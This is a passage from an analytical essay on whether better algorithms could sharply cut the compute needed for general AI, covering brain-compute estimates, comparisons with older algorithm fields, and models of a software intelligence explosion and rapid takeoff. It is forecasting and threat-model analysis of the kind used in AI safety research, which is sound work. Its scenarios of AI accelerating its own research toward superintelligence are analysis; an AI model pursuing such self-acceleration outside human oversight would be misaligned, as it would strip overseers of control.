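Distillation also distorts estimates of training compute. Someone who counts only the student's training will find a large reduction, because most of the compute went into training the teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. The Go program KataGo's ability to play with little compute likewise depended on training that used a lot.

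Other advances affect the compute needed for training and for use differently. At 10²² FLOP of training compute, the Chinchilla rule produces a better model with an eighth of the parameters, so it reduces both. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning was worth about as much as ten times more compute in the first stage of training, but reasoning models need far more compute each time they answer. For the low-compute view, falling prices are therefore much better evidence that general AI could eventually run on a small machine than that anyone could train it on one.

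### Comparison with the older fields

The table sets the main estimates for AI beside those for older fields.

| Field | Period | Algorithmic gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 66% |
| Mixed-integer programs, CPLEX | 1991–2007 | 29,530 | 90% |
| Mixed-integer programs, best solvers | 2001–2020 | 50 | 23% |
| Factoring records | 1990–2009 | about 20,000 | 68% |
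| Chess, Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013–2021 | 32 | 54% |
| Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44 | 72% |
| Language models, small training runs | 2012–2023 | about 76 | 48% |
| Language models, at 2023 compute | 2012–2023 | about 3,360 | 110% |
| Models at GPT-2's level | 2019–2026 | about 100 | 93% |

Up to 2023, language models improved somewhat faster than the fastest older field when measured at large scale, but at an ordinary rate when measured at small scale. The sixfold yearly gain estimated for more recent models is well above any rate recorded in the older fields. Part of the difference is probably real, because companies now spend far more on AI research than anyone spent on chess programs or solvers. The AI estimates also count better data as progress, which has no equivalent in factoring or linear programming, and this accounts for another part.

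Progress in language models was also more concentrated in a few large jumps than in most of the older fields with a continuous record. Measured in orders of magnitude, the change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. In Bixby's tests of CPLEX, the two best versions together accounted for 38%. But at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, its gain was only about 77-fold. The gain grew over the following years as most developers trained larger models. The low-compute view depends on a precedent for a thousandfold gain, and even this change, the largest anyone has measured in language models, initially provided less than a tenth of that.

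However, an algorithm discovered when a field already trains at very large scale could save far more compute at once than the Transformer did when it was introduced. If developers had kept building larger LSTMs until 2023 and only then discovered the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two together would have immediately cut the compute needed about 1,300-fold. In practice, developers could hardly have scaled LSTMs that far, because an LSTM has to process text in sequence and cannot use thousands of chips as easily as a Transformer can.

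Whether a small group could find such an algorithm depends on how much of its advantage appears in small experiments. The Transformer would have been easy to discover this way, since a modern version is almost eight times as efficient as an LSTM at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single GPU can perform in under a minute. The Chinchilla rule saves less than a fifth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the leading laboratories overlooked it for two years. A method that performs worse than existing ones in small tests and better only in large ones would be even harder to discover, because a group without a large cluster might abandon it before reaching the scale at which it helps.

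## Arguments from the brain and from analogy

The low-compute view concerns an algorithm that nobody has found, so its supporters need evidence other than the measured gains from known algorithms. Byrnes relies mainly on the human brain, which does everything he asks of general AI and, by his estimate, needs no more computation than a gaming PC can do. Others argue by analogy that if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for chess or optimisation by several orders of magnitude, they might do the same for AI.

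### Counting the brain's operations

Brain cells called neurons signal each other with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that cross junctions called synapses. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the brain's compute by multiplying the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes cross each one and by the number of operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one spike. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's ranges and uses the low end of most of them.

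| Quantity | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

Byrnes traces the higher synapse count partly to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Byrnes thinks the other calculation behind the count assumed that all neurons have as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. To estimate the computation per spike, he cites a model in which a neuron's input branches, or dendrites, do little more than combine signals with logical ANDs and ORs, which would take far less than one operation per spike.

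Byrnes considers 0.1 spikes per second the better guess, which makes the total 10¹³ FLOP/s. He thinks programmers could cut this by perhaps another factor of 100 if they wrote the brain's learning algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons, though he admits he does not justify that number. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few processor steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it does the same multiplication takes orders of magnitude longer. The saving would lower the requirement to 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a thousand times below his upper bound of 10¹⁴.

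A later example of his gives the extra saving less support. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduces its behaviour perfectly needs a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times as fast, whereas rougher imitations that still played the games ran on 25-megahertz PCs. Unnecessary detail can clearly take a lot of computing power, but even the rough imitations needed a processor running about eight times as fast as the console's. Carlsmith's count also already ignores nearly all of the chemistry inside a neuron. One operation per spike might be wasteful detail, like the simulated transistors, or it might be close to the minimum.

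Neurons may also do more computing than Byrnes assumes. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, mentions research suggesting that dendrites do some computing themselves, though he thinks Carlsmith's range is wide enough to cover this unless all the unknowns point in the same direction. If each spike took 100 operations, Byrnes's other values would give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 12 to 120 times what an RTX 4090 can do. But in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had arrived at 10¹³ by a different method, based on the calculations that the retina performs. The agreement gives some support to the low end, although the retina may not be typical of the brain.

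Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a computer could match the brain with fewer operations than the brain uses. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can do only about a hundred steps in a row in the time it takes to recognise something. It makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. A processor can do a billion steps in a row. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by taking the steps in turn, but the reverse does not work in general, so some calculations that take neurons many operations should take chips only a few. A possible example is the cerebellum, which contains half the brain's neurons and which Byrnes thinks is largely a workaround for slow signals.

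Yudkowsky adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. This is weaker evidence, because energy and operations are different quantities. For instance, a neuron uses energy to carry a spike along its fibre, which involves no calculation.

### Memory and how fast a chip can read it

A computer also has to store what the system knows and read it quickly enough. Byrnes guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores things that a language model of 2022 also knew, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. Judging by the size of those models, he thinks this part would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits and the whole cortex to 10¹¹, or roughly 10 gigabytes. That is a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which he explains by saying that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.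 As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seems high to him if anything.

A reader reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculates that the books alone would fill about 3 gigabytes after compression, so he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes.

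An RTX 4090 can read 10¹² bytes from its memory each second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second or 100 gigabytes ten times a second, which may be enough for thinking at human speed. Byrnes admits that he could be wrong about memory and that a system might need 10 to 100 terabytes, in line with the number of synapses. One pass at the same speed would then take 10 to 100 seconds, and holding the data would take roughly 400 to 4,000 cards. The strength of the objection about memory speed therefore depends on the estimate of how much the brain stores.

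Byrnes doubts that a brain reads through all its memories for every thought. Someone may look at a painting and not notice that it resembles a drawing from their schooldays until a friend mentions the drawing, so most memories must lie inactive until something prompts them. Computers can exploit this to some extent. Mixture-of-experts language models already use only part of their parameters at each step, though the computer still has to keep the rest in memory.

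Learning may take more memory than storing what was learned. In a correction to his essay, Byrnes suggests that a learner tracks a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. If so, developers might have to train a large system and then compress it. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, estimates that training would need about 1,000 GPUs because of memory limits. If he is right, nobody will train general AI on a gaming PC, but many companies could still afford to train it.

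### A childhood's worth of training

Byrnes's estimate of training compute treats childhood as the brain's training run. Ajeya Cotra had made a similar calculation in *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that forecast when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She multiplied the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the roughly 10⁹ seconds of childhood and adolescence to get 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI used 20 times as much to train GPT-4 and did not get general AI. If the estimate is about right, either people have a better learning algorithm than GPT-4 or they do not start learning from zero.

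Evolution may have done most of the brain's training, and Cotra also estimated the compute it used. She multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds that animals with neurons have existed by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal, assuming that nearly all of them were nematode worms. This gives 10⁴¹ FLOP, far more than any computer can perform. In her forecast, she gave this figure a weight of 10% and the childhood figure 5%.

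But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, which holds about 750 million bytes, much of it for other organs. GPT-3's parameters take up almost a thousand times as much space. A newborn's brain is therefore unlikely to contain anything like a trained language model, and evolution must have supplied something closer to a learning algorithm and its settings. Byrnes adds that the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and that people later used this same design to farm, do science and build rockets. He expects that a small team could find the settings by trial and error.

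A short program can take an enormous search to find. Evolution tested each change to the genome by growing animals and letting them compete. Researchers can search much more cleverly, and they have to search only once, because anyone who copies the result only has to do the training. The scale of evolution's search is therefore evidence that the discovery will be difficult, but much weaker evidence that training will take a lot of compute afterward.

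Brains also need very little compute for training relative to running. Byrnes's ratio for the brain, 20 years, is about seven orders of magnitude below Karnofsky's for AI. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, has suggested that brains are too large for the time they have to learn. Under the Chinchilla rule, a bigger network should learn from more examples, and one the size of the brain should keep learning for millions of years. Even one example per synapse, at three a second, would take about a million years, far longer than any animal lives.

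Byrnes thinks there is some truth in Shulman's explanation but doubts that it is the main reason, partly because he believes the brain stores much less than its synapse count suggests. The explanation also does not solve the harder puzzle. If brains and language models learned equally well, and brains just divided their compute badly between size and learning time, a language model with the same total compute should do better than a person. GPT-4 used more compute than that and still fell far short of general AI.

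### What an existence proof leaves open

Even if all these estimates are right, we can't infer from them when anyone will find the algorithm. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Moravec, who in 1988 expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second around 2010 and, in Yudkowsky's account, expected human-level AI at the same time. Such supercomputers arrived in 2008, but there was still no human-level AI. Some readers objected that this was unfair because Moravec had predicted human-level machines closer to 2030 in his book and had treated the hardware as a precondition, which would make his forecast look much better today.

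*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He claims that the compute needed for general AI depends on how much its builders know about making minds, and that nobody can put this knowledge on a graph. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He considers the brain's operation count no more informative, because AI will differ from the brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy. Karnofsky answered that he would take power use seriously too if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and had started to resemble insects at about the power insects use. He thought this was roughly what had happened with compute.

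The two main supporters of the low-compute view therefore disagree about the evidence for it. Yudkowsky is certain that a mind could run on less compute than a brain, but refuses to use biology to estimate when one will be built or how much compute it will need. Byrnes treats the brain's operation count as a fair upper bound on the compute needed by people who understand what the brain is doing. His version can be right about how much hardware a finished algorithm would need, but it gives no information about when that algorithm will be found.

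Cotra's forecast allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the compute required would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this rate to the past and argued that it implies pre-Transformer methods could match GPT-2 with only twice its compute, and 2006 methods could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He found both implausible. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on GPT-2, since their results imply a compute multiple of between 77 and about 350 for an LSTM at GPT-2's scale.

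### Do new algorithms help on old machines?

The most useful replies to Yudkowsky's essay, collected in *Biological Anchors*, discuss whether new algorithms help on hardware that predates them. The low-compute view depends on this, because it holds that one small machine will be able to do what thousands of large ones cannot do today.

In the comment with the most votes, Shulman pointed out that the compute used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human effort had grown by only a few. More compute also helps researchers try out algorithms and makes some of them attractive for the first time. He concluded that hardware had driven more of the progress than software, especially if software that depends on new hardware counts as part of hardware's contribution.

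Vanessa Kosoy found this hard to reconcile with obvious examples. She asked whether alpha-beta search could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute, or whether chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that gave canned replies, could compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm improves with more compute within a certain range, above which returns fall steeply. He suggested that old and new algorithms perform similarly at small scale, and that the new one mainly allows progress to continue where the old one has stalled. Kosoy doubted that the relation between compute and performance would stay so smooth across very different algorithms.

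Charlie Steiner objected that modern Stockfish beats old chess programs on equal hardware, except on machines too old to have the memory to load it. Christiano replied, based on hippke's tests, that modern software would have let someone win the 1995 computer world championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. At the playing strength of 2015, software looked much more important, because old programs cannot reach that level by running on faster machines. Christiano considered the 1995 comparison more relevant to takeoff. In that comparison, a team that brought twenty years of chess knowledge back in time would have reduced the compute it needed by a factor of 50. He added that the factor would be much larger against Deep Blue.

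The evidence from other fields is mixed. Xu's picture fits the number field sieve, which hardly helps below 100 digits, and the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM was under eightfold in the smallest comparison. It fits logic solving less well, since Knuth's clause-learning solver solved five times as many problems as his backtracking solver even on a computer from 1999. In Go, a trained network that plays almost without searching beats older programs running on large clusters, although nobody could have trained it on the older machines.

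Xu's view is also hard to reconcile with the brain estimates. Kosoy noted that if researchers always find the best algorithm soon after the compute for it becomes available, they should match biology once they have as much compute as biology uses. In 2022, OpenAI passed Cotra's estimate of the compute used in a human childhood. Either that estimate is too low, or evolution's contribution was essential, or researchers can miss a much better algorithm for years. Byrnes takes the last position, and his argument for an overhang depends on it.

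### How far the older fields resemble AI

The older fields show that people can overlook large efficiency gains. Chess, factoring and planning each gained several orders of magnitude from better algorithms, and planning companies left published work on cutting planes unused for more than a decade. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* collects similar experiences from a programmer who expects algorithms to beat compute by default but warns readers not to put much confidence in that view based on a few stories. Byrnes adds that people could have put wheels on suitcases and made the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 long before they did. He concedes that such delays are rare when the potential profits are extreme, as they are in AI.

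One difference is that the older problems were precisely defined, so researchers could measure how long it took to factor a number or find the cheapest plan, and work directly on reducing that time. Nobody can measure progress on general AI this way, because nobody has built it. Cotra thought this would slow AI down, since researchers would be improving stand-ins such as image recognition and might have to solve several separate problems. In the studies she relied on, of image recognition and optimisation, compute requirements halved every 13 to 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, or roughly 30% a year.

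Cotra's adjustment was in the wrong direction. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares it with Epoch AI's later estimate of about threefold a year, and attributes most of the error in her forecast to this one number. In 2023 Tom Davidson updated her model and got a median date of 2043 for general AI. With Epoch AI's figures for algorithms and compute, the same model gives 2030. Alexander thinks progress was faster than Cotra assumed because researchers have already made the easy improvements on easy tasks, while hard tasks still have many left. The threefold rate also includes better data and gains that appear only at scale, so progress on fixed hardware was slower than that. But Cotra's experience is a good reason to doubt that a vaguer goal must mean slower progress.

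Many of the largest older gains came from poor starting points. Elimination was a bad way to solve the Poisson equation on a fine grid, and Grenander's first method for the maximum subarray problem was the most obvious one. Whether this counts against the analogy depends on how good today's AI methods are. Yudkowsky describes progress as reducing the compute needed from evolution's, which he puts at 10⁴³ FLOP, towards a single brain's. He credits gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters, with about ten orders of magnitude of that reduction. On this account, training an enormous network is a poor starting point and large savings remain. Yudkowsky offers this argument to people who insist on using the brain as a guide, and does not base his own view on it.

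Far more people are also trying to make language models more efficient than ever worked on most of the older algorithms, so an easy thousandfold saving would probably not stay hidden for long. Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that deep learning had been behind most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that changes of approach may have been more frequent before 2012 only because AI was making less progress. He would not bet on software a hundred times as efficient as the brain arriving in the coming decades. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by early 2026. But most of this effort goes into improving language models, so it is better evidence that no easy saving remains within that approach than that none exists outside it.

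### A different kind of learning algorithm

Byrnes expects the compute saving to come from outside language models because he thinks they learn in the wrong way. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that almost all their ability comes from imitating human text, which teaches them quickly but helps little beyond what people already know. Brains have to work things out for themselves. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, for example, she asks him what he means instead of learning to say it herself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but Byrnes expects that a language model trained without any grammatical text would never do so.

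He thinks this is why a brain-like algorithm would not repeat the record of language models. In a note added in July 2026, he attributes much of their long series of small gains to their reliance on data and compute. A system that learned from its own experience would not need better collections of text. If it could train on a handful of chips, its developers would also need little of the engineering that keeps thousands of chips busy. That kind of work always has a ceiling, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes also points out that LSTMs and Transformers improve with compute along different curves, so a third kind of algorithm could follow yet another. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from language models, but we don't know from it which way the new curve would differ.

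In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the first versions of such an algorithm would still need very large clusters. They might match top experts only with a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. He thinks a short core algorithm wouldn't guarantee quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, but building them still took many years of research.

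Greenblatt also expects developers to combine any new algorithm with imitation, which would make it useful earlier, while it was still weak. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder the algorithm, just as a device in Alice's brain that made her repeat Bob's words would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt answers that human brains already learn from what other people do, and would probably do better with 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation on the best data.

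The two also draw different conclusions from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. Byrnes takes it to show that once a program reaches the level of a skilled human, going far beyond takes little extra work. Greenblatt estimates that this further step would take 30 to 300 times more compute, so a team that starts on one gaming card would need a small data centre.

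Another reader argued that because natural selection keeps only changes that help straight away, the brain's algorithm must have grown from many separately useful parts, perhaps twenty. The reader concluded that researchers who found a few of these parts would first get a weak or very expensive AI. Someone replied that a steam engine copied piece by piece may not move until it has its last piece. That reply is fair if researchers copy the brain, but less so if they design their own system and test each part as they add it.

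Greenblatt puts the chance of the scenario in Byrnes's essay at about 3%. He defines the scenario as a small team with less compute than 32 H100s taking a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI and while other groups are not deliberately holding back. He gives about a 10% chance to a sudden advance that comes before AI can fully automate AI research and is worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, or perhaps 400 times the effective compute. So he does not dismiss a jump nearly as large as the low-compute view requires, but mainly doubts that a small group could reach superintelligence on its own hardware.

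Critics find Byrnes's claims hard to test. One complained that he supports the boldest of them only with his own intuition, and another that the dispute quickly comes down to people's starting assumptions. Byrnes expects the new approach to look irrelevant until shortly before it overtakes people, so its absence today is to be expected whether or not he is right. Neuroscience does not yet settle the matter either. Byrnes counts dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex and calls the simulations based on them toys.

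The same uncertainty also allows the opposite conclusion. One commenter cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter adds that several recent alternatives to the Transformer match it but don't clearly beat it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most of the gains come from scale. Someone replied that the whole approach might be the bottleneck, which is what Byrnes thinks.

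His claim about language models is easier to check. He predicts that they will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. In 2025 he expected to find out "quite soon" whether he was right.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Byrnes's premises

Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the algorithm yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* he compares it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A million-dollar prize has not produced a proof, but nobody takes this to mean that none exists. He imagines the objection that companies would surely have found a proof if they had spent billions on it, as they have on AI, and answers, "Maybe! But not necessarily."

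On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof supports part of Byrnes's comparison, because able people had missed an existing answer for 167 years. Byrnes also suggested that a hard problem can have an elegant solution in hindsight, but this proof is long. The first version ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes checks of a 76,000-line version posted five days later, so most of the original length was unnecessary.

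The proof's origin is less favourable to him, because it came from the heavily funded language models that he expected to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A month earlier, according to Anthropic, an internal version of Claude had found the core algorithm of one of the two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input.

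Neither result disproves Byrnes's central claim that language models will not reach general AI. Models have no way to check a business plan as reliably as a computer can check every step of a proof. But finding a better learning algorithm is more like producing these results than like running a company, because researchers can test a candidate on small problems and measure how well it learns. This makes it harder to maintain that people will have to find such an algorithm largely without AI's help. Byrnes had considered in 2025 that AI might help, and was not sure it mattered to him, because his concern is with what happens after the algorithm is found.

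## What the evidence implies for takeoff speed

Better algorithms could lead to a takeoff in three ways, at very different speeds. A single discovery could cut the compute needed for general AI so far that existing hardware would be many times more than enough. AI could also take over the research behind ordinary small gains, so that years' worth of gains arrive within months. Or most gains could keep depending on larger computers, and AI would then improve only about as fast as companies can add chips. These routes can overlap. For instance, a discovery that greatly cut the compute needed to run AI would also let companies run many more AI systems doing research.

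### How long a 30,000-fold reduction would take

The strongest version of the low-compute view requires a 30,000-fold cut in training compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI found for language models up to 2023, the cut would take ln 30,000 / ln 3, or about 9.4 years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues found for more recent models, it would take 5.8 years. If AI made this research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, it would take about 11 months at the slower rate or 7 months at the faster one.

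A single jump takes only as long as writing efficient code, training a system and testing it. Training could be the shortest of these steps. A cluster that performs 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would perform 3 × 10²¹ in about four minutes, provided the new algorithm can use all the chips at once. Even on a hundredth of the cluster, the run would finish within a working day. Finding and fixing mistakes would probably take much longer.

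### One jump on existing hardware

The surplus after such a jump depends on how much compute the new AI needs to run. A cluster that does 10²⁶ FLOP in three months performs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per AI, it could run about 130,000 AIs at human speed; at the Metaculus median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 40. A discovery that let developers train general AI with little compute, but still required a lot to run it, would therefore give its owner a small team of AI researchers at first.

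The best precedents for a large jump come from single, well-defined problems. Physicists had been simulating magnets for decades when the cluster method of 1987 cut the computation needed for some of those simulations by a factor of about a thousand. One circuit-testing problem became 16,000 times faster to solve within two years. Gains that grow with scale also make a large jump more likely, because a method discovered late, when problems are already large, delivers the whole gain at once.

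A thousandfold jump is possible, but whole fields have rarely moved that fast, and the record suggests that such a jump is unlikely in any given year. In Bixby's tests of planning software, the largest gain from a single release was about tenfold. The number field sieve was about seven times as fast as the quadratic sieve on a 130-digit number factored in 1996. At the compute levels of 2017, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 100. In the survey of 113 algorithm families, a family in the n³ class had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to n². Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, list a large algorithmic advance as one route to a fast takeoff and cite the reasoning models of 2024 as a precedent. But those models use more compute for each answer, so they did not free up hardware in the way an overhang requires.

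### When AI research speeds itself up

Small gains could add up almost as quickly if AI did the research and each gain made the AI researchers more productive. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains this condition with a simple model. In the model, hardware stays fixed and AI does all the research.

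Suppose one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AIs, but further improvements are harder to find. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they need 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Returns diminish in both cases. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the number of AIs writing them doubles each time.

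Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get faster without any new hardware, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, they get slower.

The table applies this formula to the worked example. A threefold yearly gain means doubling every 7.6 months, so if AI makes research ten times as fast, the first doubling takes 23 days.

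| r | Time to a 100-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a 30,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 months | 3.3 years | 15 years |
| 1 | 5 months | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 1.4 | 3 months | 3.6 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |

With r at 0.7, the full reduction takes longer than the 9.4 years it would take at today's pace, because today's pace depends on companies adding researchers and chips every year, whereas in this model only software improves. Even so, the first hundredfold gain takes little more than a year. Davidson argued similarly in a 2023 talk at Anthropic that even if progress eventually slows, a temporary tenfold speed-up could produce four orders of magnitude of progress in a year. The AI at the start of that year would already be able to do all the work of a leading laboratory's researchers.

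If algorithms could cut training compute by at most a factor of 100 or 1,000, progress would stop at the times in the second or third column. Takeoff could still be fast, but training would need 10²⁴ or 10²³ FLOP, more than a single gaming PC could do in a year. Forethought expects r to fall towards zero near such a limit but sees no reason for the limit to be close to the first AI that can automate research. It notes that developers will probably train that AI with orders of magnitude more compute than a human brain uses while growing up. This argument depends on the accuracy of estimates of the brain's compute.

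### Estimates of r from older fields

The older fields matter here because researchers can compare how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew. Forethought takes most of its estimates from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of data needed | 1.6 |
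| SAT solving | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The highest estimate of r, about 4, is the weakest. It divides the median improvement of 28% a year in Sherry and Thompson's survey by the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. But 28% is the median for problems with a billion items. The median is 15% for a million items, which gives an r of about 2, and 6% for a thousand items, which gives slightly less than 1. Whether r is above the threshold of 1 therefore depends on the problem size chosen, even though the discoveries are the same. Growth in the number of programmers is also a poor measure of research effort, because most programmers do not work on better algorithms for textbook problems.

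The estimate for image recognition has a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for chess, which has some of the most careful records of any field, is below 1. In all these fields, computers became much faster during the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from hardware.

Forethought thinks r for AI could be up to twice as high as the estimates suggest, because developers can combine better training with other improvements, such as software that lets a model use tools. It allows another factor of up to two for new abilities that efficiency measurements miss. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which Forethought lowers to between 0.5 and 2 because its scenario keeps hardware fixed. The adjustments are guesses, and the final range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

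The history of solvers also gives mixed support to this route. Mixed-integer programming improved through a long series of modest ideas, the kind of work that many AI researchers could do at once. But linear programming almost stopped improving after 2004, and each new idea for mixed-integer programming helped a smaller share of problems than earlier ideas had, even though computing power kept growing in both fields. This slowdown may not apply to AI researchers, because people did all of this work, and in 2026 AI found algorithms that people had missed for decades.

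### Experiments that need compute

Machine-learning researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works, and tests take compute. If hardware stays fixed, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. In Davidson's view this is the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, and he examines it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

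Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the compute for experiments, both equal to 1 today. The speed of progress is then (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the speed can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however many AIs do the research. The last column of the table shows the worked example's 9.4 years divided by this maximum.

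| ρ | Maximum speed compared with today | Shortest time for a 30,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4.7 years |
| −0.4 | 6 | 20 months |
| −0.2 | 32 | 3.5 months |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 3 days |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

Epoch AI had cited a value of −0.4, from a study of labour and machinery in US manufacturing. With that value, AI could never make research ten times as fast, even without counting diminishing returns. Davidson says economists' estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

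Several of his reasons concern how economists measure ρ. Their data come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers who answered a survey was that research would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. A factory with too many workers needs years to reorganise, but fast AIs might reorganise their research within weeks.

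He also argues that the scarce input is the number of experiments, which can grow without new chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can test twice as many models of a given ability. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from small models.

A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, since some methods work only at scale. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though laboratories can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. The results of Gundlach and colleagues weaken this reply. Much of the measured progress came from a few old discoveries whose advantage grew with scale, so progress could have stayed fast even if researchers were finding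 fewer new ones.

A commenter raised a more basic problem with the formula, which treats labour and compute symmetrically. Researchers whose only computer was a man with an abacus could use it to wrongly conclude that modern chips would make their work only a few times faster. The maximum speed depends on assuming that labour and compute are equally scarce today, which nobody has shown.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware, despite bottlenecks. That growth is slightly more than the low-compute view requires. His range is wide because the key number, ρ, is still a guess for AI research.

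### Epoch's estimate and its call for experiments

Compute can also push r below 1 without setting a strict maximum speed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI essay by Ho and Whitfill (2025), estimates r from OpenAI's growth. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold per year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and algorithms became about three times as efficient. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Compute made up roughly two thirds of research costs, so the essay gives it two thirds of the weight. Dividing the logarithm for efficiency by the weighted average of those for compute and staff gives 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96.

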